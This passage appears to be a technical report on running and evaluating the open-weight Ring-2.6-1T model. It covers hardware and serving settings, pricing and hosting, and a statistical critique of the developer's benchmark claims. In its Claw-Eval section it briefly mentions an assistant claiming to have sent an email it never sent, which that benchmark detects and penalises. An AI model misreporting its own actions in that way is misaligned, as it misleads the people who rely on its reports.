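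The model fits on a single machine with eight H200s, but only tightly. Each GPU has 141 GB of memory, and the weights take up 119 GB of it. With the setting in SGLang's guide, the weights and cache can use 95% of the memory, which leaves about 15 GB per GPU for conversations. The new attention needs little memory for long contexts, but with plain tensor parallelism every GPU holds its own copy of the compressed MLA cache, because all the heads share it. A conversation of 131,072 tokens takes up about 1.5 GB on each GPU, so roughly ten fit at once.

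The 95% setting is also necessary on the four GB300s. With the 80% that the guide recommends for B200s, the software could use at most 230 GB of each GPU's 288 GB, which is less than the weights alone require.

### SGLang or vLLM

Both programs can run the model. At release, inclusionAI told users on the model card to install Ant Group's own version of SGLang. The later guide uses ordinary SGLang, tested with version 0.5.11, so most users no longer need Ant Group's version.

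The version number matters more for vLLM, whose guide recommends 0.20.2 or newer. Version 0.20.1 first corrected how vLLM applies RoPE, the method of marking positions, in this model's MLA layers, and the guide calls this fix "load-bearing". Without it, the ten layers that do the exact lookup could receive wrong token positions. The model might still write fluently, so a question about one detail in a long document would be a better test for the fault than a short chat.

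Agent work needs two more settings in SGLang, each of which selects a parser. The first parser converts the model's tool calls, written as text with XML tags around the argument names and values, into calls that another program can carry out. SGLang's guide recommends the parser written for GLM models and warns that the one for Qwen models doesn't convert these calls. With the wrong parser, an agent may appear to ignore its tools even though it tried to use them. The second parser separates the reasoning from the answer.

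The guides also tell users to switch on "trust remote code", which lets Python code from the model's download run on the user's machine. A careful operator would read that code and pin its version, so that a later change to the download can't alter a working server.

### 128K or 256K tokens of context

The model has a context window of 131,072 tokens as released, and a method called YaRN extends it to 262,144. vLLM's guide lists the shorter limit, while OpenRouter listed the longer one for its hosted version. People who run the model on SGLang have to configure YaRN themselves to get the longer limit.

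YaRN changes how RoPE rotates its pairs of numbers. Some pairs rotate quickly and pass through every angle many times in a long text. Others rotate so slowly that a token beyond the usual limit produces an angle the model wasn't trained on. YaRN slows those pairs down, here by a factor of two, so that position 262,144 gives the angle that position 131,072 gave before. It doesn't change the fast pairs because the model uses them to distinguish the order of nearby words.

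Ant Group trained the base model on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, so texts of that length are not entirely new to it. But serving software often applies YaRN to short prompts too, where it can slightly reduce accuracy. Users who never need more than 131,072 tokens should probably leave YaRN off. A 262,144-token conversation also takes twice as much cache as a 131,072-token one, so the eight H200s would hold about five full-length conversations instead of ten.

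The prompt, reasoning and answer must all fit within the context. Haimaker also lists an output limit of 65,536 tokens. If an agent leaves room for that much output, its files and instructions can total at most 65,536 tokens with the shorter setting, or 196,608 with YaRN.

### High or xhigh reasoning effort

inclusionAI recommends high, the lower setting, for agent work with many calls, and xhigh for mathematics, scientific research and other problems where the model may need to explore several approaches.

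The model's chat template, a short program that turns each conversation into the text the model reads, adds the chosen reasoning effort level to the prompt. SGLang accepts "high" in its ordinary reasoning effort field, but users have to send "xhigh" through a separate field that passes it directly to the template.

vLLM's guide instead lists low, medium and high. These names may come from a general convention for reasoning models, since inclusionAI describes only the two levels. The template may accept "low" without making the model reason any less, if training never taught the model what that setting means. A more serious risk is that a user picks "high" as the top of vLLM's list and unknowingly gets inclusionAI's lower level. Scores from such a run would not be comparable with the ones inclusionAI reports for xhigh. Users can check by running a few hard problems several times at each setting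 and comparing the lengths of the reasoning.

### Price and speed

In May 2026, the hosting company Novita AI charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to the model comparison site LLM Reference (2026). The June listing *inclusionAI* (2026) shows OpenRouter charging a quarter of those prices, $0.075 and $0.625, with Novita running the model. That suggests a temporary discount. On 25 July, the comparison site ModelCompare still listed the model at full price on Novita, with a lower rate of $0.06 per million tokens for cached input, which is text the server has recently processed and can reuse.

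The *InclusionAI* page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed an average price of $0.52 per million tokens in late October. The company assumes that 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. Its figure matches Novita's full prices only if cached input costs as much as new input. With Novita's July discount for cached input, the average would be about $0.35.

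Providers charge for reasoning as output, so the length of the reasoning can affect the cost far more than the length of the answer. The table shows the cost of one hypothetical task at the full price. The two reasoning lengths are illustrative, not measurements of high and xhigh.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 10,000 tokens, $0.003 | 10,000 tokens, $0.003 |
| Reasoning | 4,000 tokens, $0.010 | 40,000 tokens, $0.100 |
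| Answer | 1,000 tokens, $0.0025 | 1,000 tokens, $0.0025 |
| Total cost | $0.0155 | $0.1055 |
| Time to write at 118 tokens a second | 42 seconds | 5 minutes 47 seconds |

Input accounts for more of the cost when the model runs as an agent, because each call sends the whole history again. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, starts with 10,000 tokens of context, adds 2,000 per call and writes 1,000 per call. It sends 2.95 million input tokens and writes 50,000. Without caching, the job costs about $1.01, of which $0.89 is for input. If Novita caches all the earlier text and bills it at the cached rate, the total falls to about $0.33.

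The speed in the table comes from Artificial Analysis, whose October page gives 118 tokens a second in one place and 124 in another. The June listing gives 66 as the best throughput at the time. The increase since June may reflect better software, different hardware or a less busy server, so none of these figures is a fixed property of the model.

Artificial Analysis also reports a wait of about 20 seconds before the answer begins, most of which is an allowance for reasoning. In its table, the reasoning time multiplied by the writing speed comes to about 2,000 tokens for Ring-2.6-1T and the newer Ling models, so Artificial Analysis seems to assume the same amount of reasoning for each model. On a hard problem that needs 40,000 reasoning tokens, the user would wait more than five and a half minutes for the answer to begin.

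Running the model privately is expensive for a single user. Suppose a machine with eight suitable GPUs rents for $24 an hour. At 118 tokens a second, one continuous conversation produces about 425,000 tokens in that hour. Novita would have charged about $1.06 for that output. Renting saves money only when the machine handles many conversations at once, though a hospital or bank might accept the cost to keep its data on its own systems.

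### Whether anyone still hosts it

Hosted access had largely disappeared by late 2026. On 2 November, OpenRouter's *inclusionAI* (2026) page still described Ring-2.6-1T but listed no price or provider for it, although it gave prices for some newer Ling models. By 22 November, Artificial Analysis had dropped Ring-2.6-1T from its list of inclusionAI's models. Haimaker's undated page offers access at OpenRouter's old discounted prices, so Haimaker may have been reselling a service that no longer exists. On 4 December, Artificial Analysis still listed one provider for the sister model, Ling-2.6-1T, but marked the model as deprecated.

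Ant Group's newer models are easier to obtain and cheaper to run. *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the company released that model's weights in October. At one byte per parameter, they need little more than half the memory of Ring-2.6-1T's. In November, OpenRouter listed Ling 3.1 Flash with a million-token context at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.225 per million output tokens. At those prices, the task with long reasoning would cost about one cent instead of eleven if it used the same number of tokens. Someone who needs Ring-2.6-1T itself, for example to reproduce a published score, will probably have to rent GPUs and load the weights.

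## What inclusionAI's benchmark claims show

inclusionAI names models that Ring-2.6-1T beats on only two tests, and both claims are weaker than they sound. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a verified score about 11 points higher than Ring-2.6-1T's. On PinchBench, Ring-2.6-1T scored above GPT-5.4's average in public results but below its best run. inclusionAI claims less for Claw-Eval, which it spells "ClawEval", and the public scores support that claim better. The table lists the scores that inclusionAI published with the weights.

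| Benchmark | Tasks | Effort | Score | inclusionAI's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | 23 in version 1 | high | 87.60 | "notably higher" than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Claw-Eval | 300 | high | 63.82 | among the top comparable models |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom part | 114 | high | 95.32 | less than 1 point below the best |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 in the public set | xhigh | 66.18 | above Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 |
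| AIME 2026 | 30 | xhigh | 95.83 | level with several leading models |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | xhigh | 88.27 | no comparison with a named model |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | not given | 74 | no comparison with a named model |

The model card's text names rival models but doesn't give their scores. The rival scores below come from the models' developers, the benchmarks' own results and sites that collect published figures.

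### ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives examples as pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape and recolour it to match the smallest. Every square of the answer has to be right, so guessing almost never works. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour.

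ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has several sets of puzzles. Anyone can download the public evaluation set of 120. ARC Prize verifies scores on a semi-private set, as its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows for one model. It judges its competition on a private set, on which the best entry of 2025 scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Competition entries run under tight computing limits, and the winner spent only $0.20 per task, so the 24% is a poor guide to how a large commercial model would do.

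Google reports a verified score of 77.1% for its model in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, three months before Ring-2.6-1T, so the figure was available when inclusionAI wrote that Ring's 66.18% surpassed Gemini's result.

inclusionAI may have tested Gemini itself and obtained a lower score, perhaps on different puzzles. The card's text doesn't name the set, but ARC Prize runs the semi-private one itself, so inclusionAI probably used the public one. In that case, 66.18% is equivalent to 79.4 of 120 puzzles. The fraction could come from averaging several runs, or from part marks on puzzles with more than one test grid. The public set is a weaker test, because its puzzles and answers have been online since March 2025 and may have entered the training text of any later model. But this would help Gemini as well, so it is an unlikely reason for Gemini to score 11 points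 less than it did on the semi-private set.

The number of attempts could matter more. Li and colleagues list the 66.18% as pass@2, meaning the model had two attempts at each puzzle and needed only one to be right. This is the usual rule for the test, and Wizwand's *Abstraction and Reasoning on ARC-AGI 2 (public evaluation)* lists a dozen earlier results the same way. If the two attempts are independent, a pass@2 score of 66% could correspond to a single-attempt score anywhere from 42% to 66%. It would be 42% if every puzzle is equally hard for the model, since the chance of failing twice is then 0.58 × 0.58, or about 34%, and 66% if the model always solves some puzzles and never solves the rest.

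By the same calculation, Gemini's score could fall from 77.1% to as low as 52% with one attempt, so a comparison that gave Ring-2.6-1T two attempts and Gemini one could put Ring-2.6-1T ahead. There is no evidence that inclusionAI made this mistake, but it would be enough to explain the claim.

Reasoning effort is a less likely explanation, because inclusionAI compared Ring-2.6-1T at xhigh with Gemini at high, the top of Gemini's three levels according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. A low output limit could have lowered Gemini's score, since a model that runs out of tokens before it finishes the grid gets no credit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also marks missing outputs as wrong.

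The claim about Claude Opus 4.7 also looks doubtful. *ARC-AGI-2*, a list of developers' own figures on There's AI For That, has the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 69.2%, which is above Ring-2.6-1T's score. Opus 4.7 would have to score lower than Opus 4.6 for inclusionAI's claim to hold under the same conditions. The list also has GPT-5.4 at 73.3%, which may be why inclusionAI's text leaves it out of this comparison.

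A verified 66% would still have been a strong result. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 60.4% for Kimi K3, which came out two months after Ring-2.6-1T and has nearly three times as many parameters, and 61.3% for an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ring-2.6-1T is older and smaller than both and may have done better. But the score inclusionAI reported could also be higher because the public puzzles are easier for models than the semi-private ones.

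Ring-2.6-1T's 66% was already well below the record when the model launched. OpenAI had reported 85.0% for GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier, in April 2026. ARC Prize then recorded 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### PinchBench

PinchBench tests a model inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act as a personal assistant with access to files, web tools and other software. Kilo Code, a company that hosts such assistants, made the test to help its customers choose a model.

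Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* describes the 23 tasks of version 1. In one, the assistant must turn a request in ordinary language into a calendar file with the right date, time and attendees. Other tasks include sorting a batch of emails by urgency, finding five real technology conferences, writing a 500-word blog post and remembering a fact from one session to the next. A Python script can check the calendar file, while Claude Opus grades the blog post against a rubric. Some tasks combine the two methods.

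These tasks are short compared with the software repairs that inclusionAI emphasizes. A high score is evidence that a model can use tools and follow instructions, but not that it can keep making progress on a large job for hours.

Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on PinchBench* lists the scores of six models from March 2026. It gives each model's best score and its average.

| Model | Best | Average |
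|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5 | 81.6 |
| KAT-Coder-V2 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 82.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 75.9 |
| GLM-5 | 86.4 | 80.3 |

Ring-2.6-1T's 87.60 is at least 5 points higher than every average in the table. It would rank third among the best scores, 2.9 points behind GPT-5.4 and 0.9 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. So "notably higher" is accurate if 87.60 is an average and inclusionAI compared it with other averages. If 87.60 is the best of several runs, the claim about GPT-5.4 is wrong and the lead over Gemini is negligible. The card's text doesn't specify which it is. Kilo sensibly recommends choosing a model by its average score, since one that scores 90% once and 60% the next time isn't ready for real use.

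inclusionAI probably didn't run the rival models itself. On the model card for *Ling-2.6-flash*, a smaller sister model, it explains that it took the rivals' PinchBench scores from the official leaderboard as of 20 April 2026, in whatever mode Kilo had run them ("potentially Reasoning Mode"). If it did the same for Ring-2.6-1T a few weeks later, it compared its own run with runs by Kilo.

The effort settings for the rival results are also uncertain. inclusionAI labels these results "GPT-5.4 xHigh" and "Gemini-3.1-Pro high", but Kilo began scoring reasoning levels separately only in version 2.0 of the test. If the labels are right, the comparison favored the rivals, since Ring-2.6-1T ran at the lower of its two levels.

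Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* describes faults in version 1. The leaderboard averaged only the tasks a model had completed, so a model that did one easy task perfectly would outrank one that scored 94.8% on all 23. One task was nearly impossible. The grading program sometimes started before the record of the assistant's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without warning.

The fault with incomplete runs may still affect a later leaderboard, Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw*. Kimi K2.6 has a best score of 100% there and an average of 91.0%, but its average time is only 1 minute 19 seconds, while other models take between 7 minutes and nearly 5 hours. A run of a few tasks would explain the perfect score and the speed, so the entry is poor evidence that Kimi K2.6 outperforms Ring-2.6-1T. The wide range of times among the other models suggests that their runs used different versions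 of the test too. The top 20 doesn't include Ring-2.6-1T, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

PinchBench version 2.0 has 148 tasks and usually uses Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, as its judge. Developers who run the benchmark themselves also choose their own setups. *ClawGym II* (2026) uses 30 tasks from the 10 April 2026 set, leaving out those that involve images and other media, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) uses version 2 with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge and allows three hours per task. All of these results are labelled PinchBench, so readers can't tell which published scores are comparable with inclusionAI's 87.60 without knowing the version and judge behind it.

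### Claw-Eval

Claw-Eval also tests practical assistant work, but with more tasks and much stricter marking. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks assembled by researchers from Peking University and the University of Hong Kong. Of these, 161 are general office work, such as scheduling or moving data between systems. Another 101 involve video, documents, images or visual design, and 38 are conversations in which a simulated client holds back important facts until the model asks. Ye and colleagues criticize PinchBench because it measures the model and the surrounding software together, so a good score can't be credited to the model alone. Claw-Eval runs every model with the same software and tools.

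Each run takes place in a fresh sandbox, with imitation services such as email and customer records outside it. These services log every request. An assistant that reports sending an email it never sent therefore loses marks, even if its report is convincing. The score for one attempt is

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha\, s_{\text{completion}} + \beta\, s_{\text{robustness}}), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

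Completion measures how much of the task the model did. Robustness is the share of failing tools it recovered from. Safety multiplies the whole expression, so a model that finishes a task perfectly but breaks a safety rule can score zero.

On Claw-Eval, a model attempts each task three times and passes an attempt if it scores above 0.75. Pass@3 counts the tasks it passes at least once, while Pass^3 counts those it passes all three times. A model with an 80% chance of passing each attempt would have a Pass@3 of 99% and a Pass^3 of 51%. Since March 2026, Claw-Eval has used Pass^3 as its main measure to keep lucky runs from counting.

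inclusionAI doesn't specify which measure its 63.82 is, but the results for other models make Pass^3 the only plausible one. On the general tasks, an average score of 63.82 would have been second from last among the models that Ye and colleagues tested, and so would a Pass@3 of 63.82. Neither fits the claim that the model ranks "among the top".

The number of tasks behind the score is less clear. In the results list beside the card, inclusionAI files the score under "General", the group of 161 tasks, but no whole number of passes out of 161 gives 63.82%: 102 gives 63.35% and 103 gives 63.98%. Passing 127 out of 199 does give 63.82%, and 199 is the total number of general and conversation tasks, which Ye and colleagues combine into an overall score. Ring-2.6-1T most likely passed 127 of these 199 tasks on all three attempts, though an average over several complete evaluations could also produce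 the figure.

| Pass^3 in April 2026, % | General tasks | General and conversation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2 | 40.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.6 | 37.2 |

Ring-2.6-1T would come third in either column, ahead of both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is a better result than inclusionAI's wording suggests. inclusionAI may have been cautious because it used an older leaderboard. In its comparison for Ling-2.6-flash, it took rival models' scores from the 25 March version. Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on Claw-Eval* lists GPT-5.4 at 66.3 that month, above Ring-2.6-1T's score, and Gemini at 50. Wizwand labels these figures Pass@3, but they are probably Pass^3, since GPT-5.4's Pass@3 in the April results is 75.8.

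Claw-Eval had only 139 tasks at one stage, and GPT-5.4's score fell by about 6 points between the March and April results. That drop is larger than Ring-2.6-1T's lead over GPT-5.4, so which model ranks higher depends on the test version used for GPT-5.4. The comparison is fair only if both models are scored on the same version.

The April results also come from runs in which every tool worked. When Ye and colleagues made the simulated services fail at random, Pass^3 dropped by up to 24 points while Pass@3 hardly changed. The models could usually still finish a task at least once in three tries, but they succeeded on all three less often. inclusionAI describes Ring-2.6-1T as stable in long workflows, and a run with failing tools would test that directly.

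### The other four tests

In the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark from the software company Sierra, a second language model plays a customer with a problem such as mobile data that has stopped working. The agent has to follow company rules and talk the customer through steps on their phone, such as turning off flight mode. A program then checks whether the problem is solved. Ring-2.6-1T's score of 95.32% is consistent with 326 successes in 342 attempts, which would be three runs of the 114 tasks. One task is worth 0.9 percentage points, so the model finished about one task behind the best score.

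inclusionAI may have made this test slightly easier. For Ling-2.6-flash, it changed the telecom prompts so that the simulated customer stated requests clearly and didn't end the conversation too soon, and it had GPT-5.2 play the customer. It followed the procedure of GLM-5's developers, and the changes are reasonable, since a confused customer isn't the agent's fault. But scores from the original prompts are then not quite comparable.

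AIME 2026 consists of two papers of 15 problems each from the Mathematical Association of America. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. A score of 95.83% is 28.75 problems out of 30, which has to be an average over repeated runs, such as 115 correct answers out of 120 over four runs. The claim that Ring-2.6-1T is level with leading models is fair, but scores this high leave little room for any model to pull ahead.

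GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Ring-2.6-1T scored 88.27% in inclusionAI's tests and 85.7% in Artificial Analysis's, according to LLMBase. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*.

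inclusionAI reports that Ring-2.6-1T scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, repairing 370 of the 500 software faults. It has also reported 76.28% for its reinforcement learning run. Google reported 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 33 more repairs than Ring-2.6-1T's 370. inclusionAI lists the 74% beside the model card but doesn't discuss it in the text, a notable omission for a model meant for engineering work.

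### How much of each margin could be chance

Scores can vary by chance between runs. On Claw-Eval's general tasks, the typical spread between runs was only about 1.2 points. PinchBench scores seem to vary much more, since GPT-5.4's best score was 8.9 points above its average.

Chance also affects which questions a test contains. A test is a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have suited some models better. For a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error from this source is

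$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For GPQA Diamond, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8827 \times 0.1173/198}$, or about 2.3 points. The usual rough margin of two standard errors on either side gives a range of 84% to 93%. For the 30 problems of AIME, the standard error is about 3.6 points, slightly more than one problem. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance in single attempts, but they don't make up for the small number of problems.

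The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This somewhat overstates the error when both models answered the same questions, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. In the table, "clear" means a margin of more than two standard errors, "probable" means one to two, and "tie" means less than one. For ARC-AGI-2, the calculation assumes the semi-private set also has 120 puzzles. For PinchBench, where tasks can earn partial credit, the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error.

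| Test | Compared with | Ring-2.6-1T's margin | Standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench, rival's average | GPT-5.4 | +6.0 | up to 10.6 | tie |
| PinchBench, rival's average | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | up to 11.3 | probable win |
| PinchBench, rival's best | GPT-5.4 | −2.9 | up to 9.2 | tie |
| PinchBench, rival's best | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.9 | up to 9.9 | tie |
| Claw-Eval, 199 tasks | GPT-5.4 | +3.5 | 4.9 | tie |
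| Claw-Eval, 199 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.0 | 4.9 | probable win |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom part | best model | less than 1 behind | 2.6 | tie |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.4 | −7.1 | 5.9 | probable loss |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10.9 | 5.8 | probable loss |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.0 | 2.8 | clear loss |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.6 | 2.6 | clear loss |

Ring-2.6-1T has no clear wins in the table and two clear losses, both on tests where inclusionAI's text doesn't compare it with a named model. Choosing which results to highlight can make an average model look exceptional. Seven tests and two main rivals make 14 comparisons, and a model exactly as good as both rivals would come out ahead in about seven of them by luck.

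The agent tests are still the most favourable evidence for Ring-2.6-1T, and it may be better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at agent work, but PinchBench is too small to establish this. Each of its 23 tasks is worth about 4.3 points, so even the 6-point lead over GPT-5.4's average is less than one and a half tasks. If inclusionAI published its result for each task, outsiders could compare the models task by task and learn much more from the same benchmark.

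## What independent tests found

Artificial Analysis got almost the same results as inclusionAI on the two tests they both ran on Ring-2.6-1T. But the model scored far below the rivals named on its model card on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. LLMBase, a site that reprints Artificial Analysis's results, listed Ring-2.6-1T at 38.5 in June 2026. On the same version of the index, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both scored 57, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model with a trillion parameters, scored 54.

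Artificial Analysis's own posts support the rivals' figures. *Kimi K2.6* (20 April 2026) scores Kimi K2.6 at 54 and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at 57 each. Google's best model at the time was Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's was GPT-5.4, and *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* also reports that the two were virtually tied. The evidence for the 38.5 is less direct. CloudPrice, another comparison site, shows the same number, but both sites copy their figures from Artificial Analysis, so their agreement isn't a second measurement.

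### How Artificial Analysis tests a model

Version 4.0 of the index, in use from January to June 2026, gave equal weight to agent work, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning. The table lists the ten tests with Ring-2.6-1T's scores from LLMBase and its early June rank among all tested models from CloudPrice. Three of the tests have no score on either site.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Score, % | Rank |
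|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | produce office work such as presentations | not listed | |
| Agents | Tau2-Bench Telecom | help a simulated phone customer | 92.4 | 43 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | complete tasks on a command line | 28.8 | 92 |
| Coding | SciCode | write Python for research problems | 42.4 | 59 |
| General | AA-LCR | reason over long documents | 64.3 | 60 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | recall facts, or admit to not knowing | not listed | |
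| General | IFBench | follow precise instructions | 44.6 | 176 |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | answer very hard expert questions | 18.3 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | answer graduate-level science questions | 85.7 | 44 |
| Science | CritPt | solve research-level physics problems | not listed | |

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, without worked examples. It lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developers allow, and it repeats a failed request up to 30 times so that a busy server doesn't lower the model's score. On most tests, the score is pass@1, the share of all attempts that succeed. On Tau2-Bench Telecom, for example, each model attempts 114 tasks three times, for a total of 342 attempts.

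A presentation has no single right answer, so GDPval-AA uses a judge model to compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis then converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

LLMBase doesn't weight all the tests in a category equally. It gives Ring-2.6-1T a coding score of 33.3, which is the average of the model's two coding results if Terminal-Bench Hard (28.8) counts twice as much as SciCode (42.4).

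### Close agreement on two tests

Artificial Analysis measured 85.7% on GPQA Diamond and inclusionAI measured 88.27%, a difference of about five out of 198 questions. On Tau2-Bench Telecom, Artificial Analysis measured 92.4% and inclusionAI measured 95.32%, a difference of about ten out of 342 attempts.

Differences in procedure could easily account for gaps this small. Artificial Analysis uses an Alibaba model, Qwen3 235B, to play the telecom customer, while inclusionAI used GPT-5.2 and clearer prompts when it tested a sister model. inclusionAI ran GPQA Diamond at xhigh, and Artificial Analysis may have used the lower setting. Artificial Analysis also tests models through hosted services, so the choice of host can affect scores. By August 2026, it had launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index, announced under the heading "Same Model, Different Accuracy" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

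Codersera (2026), a company blog, warned at the release that claims like inclusionAI's had repeatedly failed under neutral testing that year. These two scores held up well, which is good evidence that inclusionAI reported its own model's results honestly. They don't resolve the disputed comparisons on ARC-AGI-2 and PinchBench, because the index doesn't include those benchmarks.

### The tests missing from the card

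inclusionAI's card has no scores for Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench Hard or IFBench, and Ring-2.6-1T did much worse on all three.

Specialists in many fields wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam to be at the limit of what experts know. Ring-2.6-1T answered 18.3% correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the three best open-weight models of April scored 34% to 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

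Terminal-Bench Hard is the closest of the ten tests to the engineering work inclusionAI designed the model for. The model works through a command line on 44 tasks, such as modernising a COBOL program, recovering a password or writing an interpreter for an old type of processor. It must pass all of a task's automatic checks to succeed. Ring-2.6-1T succeeded in 38 of 132 attempts, or 28.8%. The three open-weight leaders scored 43% to 46%, and Gemini scored 54%.

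So inclusionAI's scores can be accurate even if the model is far behind overall. Ring-2.6-1T ranks highest on the two tests that both sides ran, at 43rd and 44th. On the other five tests with known results, it ranks between 59th and 176th.

The shared tests also do little to separate models. On Tau2-Bench Telecom, Ring-2.6-1T scored 92.4% and Kimi K2.6 scored 96%. In a newsletter, Doroshenko lists JT-35B-Flash, whose name suggests 35 billion parameters, at 99.1%. When small models get nearly everything right, the test can't measure how much better a large one is.

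The index also gives more weight to harder tests. In version 4.1, GPQA Diamond counts for 6% and Humanity's Last Exam for 12% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's reported GPQA score for Gemini is 8.6 points above Ring-2.6-1T's, which adds only half a point to Gemini's lead on the index. The 26.7-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam adds 3.2 points. Terminal-Bench Hard made up two thirds of the coding category in version 4.0, so the 25.2-point difference there adds another 4.2. Together, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench Hard account for about 7 of the 18.5 points between the models. Much of the rest probably comes from the three tests without a listed score for Ring-2.6-1T.

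### The gain over Ring-1T

Ring-2.6-1T is much better than Ring-1T, which Artificial Analysis' *Ring-1T* dates to 13 October 2025, seven months earlier. The table compares both with Ling-2.6-1T, the instant sister model, whose test scores come from Artificial Analysis. Ring-1T reportedly had the scores shown, two of which correspond to whole numbers of attempts (90 of 342 on Tau2-Bench and 9 of 132 on Terminal-Bench Hard).

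| Test, % | Ring-1T | Ling-2.6-1T (instant) | Ring-2.6-1T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench Telecom | 26.3 | 89.8 | 92.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 6.8 | 31.1 | 28.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.4 | 75.2 | 85.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| IFBench | | 56.9 | 44.6 |

Ring-2.6-1T improved most over Ring-1T on agent tasks, where Ant Group had acknowledged that the older model was weak. The success rate more than tripled on Tau2-Bench Telecom and more than quadrupled on Terminal-Bench Hard, while the GPQA Diamond score rose by only 8.3 points. Some of the Tau2 gain could come from better formatting, since an agent fails if the test software can't read its tool calls, however well it reasons.

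Ling-2.6-1T shows these gains too, scoring 89.8% on Tau2-Bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench Hard without a long reasoning phase. Most of the progress in agent work therefore seems to come from what it shares with Ring-2.6-1T, such as the rebuilt base and its extra training text, or from similar agent training in both. The scores give little support for crediting the gains to the reinforcement learning that Ant Group ran on Ring-2.6-1T, to KPop in particular, or to long reasoning in general.

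### Where reasoning didn't help

Reasoning clearly helped on hard questions. Ring-2.6-1T scored 10.5 points higher than Ling-2.6-1T on GPQA Diamond and more than twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam. Its index score is higher too. Design for Online, which also reprints Artificial Analysis's data, listed Ling-2.6-1T at 33.6 in June.

The instant model succeeded in 41 attempts on Terminal-Bench Hard and Ring-2.6-1T in 38, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap is 2.3 points, and its standard error is almost 10 points, estimated by the same method as for inclusionAI's scores. Surprisingly, a model built to plan and work through long tasks showed no measurable advantage over one that answers at once.

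The test's limits may have held Ring-2.6-1T back, though Artificial Analysis found that they mostly stopped models stuck in an unsuccessful loop and made no consistent difference to performance. Each attempt ended after 100 steps or a total of one million input tokens. Because every step sends the history again, a model whose history grows by 500 tokens a step reaches the token limit after about 62 steps, and one whose history grows by 2,000 tokens a step reaches it after about 31. A thinking model would reach that limit sooner if the test software keeps its reasoning in the history.

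A later test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has looser limits, allowing 250 steps with no token limit. LLMBase's July page lists a coding score of 42.8 for Ring-2.6-1T, which implies about 43% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 if SciCode still counted half as much. Both the tasks and the limits changed, so it's unclear which caused the improvement from 28.8%.

The instant model's lead on IFBench is real. The 12.3-point difference is about three standard errors and amounts to 36 of the 294 questions. The test asks for answers that meet exact conditions, which a program checks. For example, an instruction might require the word "river" exactly three times, and an otherwise good answer that uses it four times would fail.

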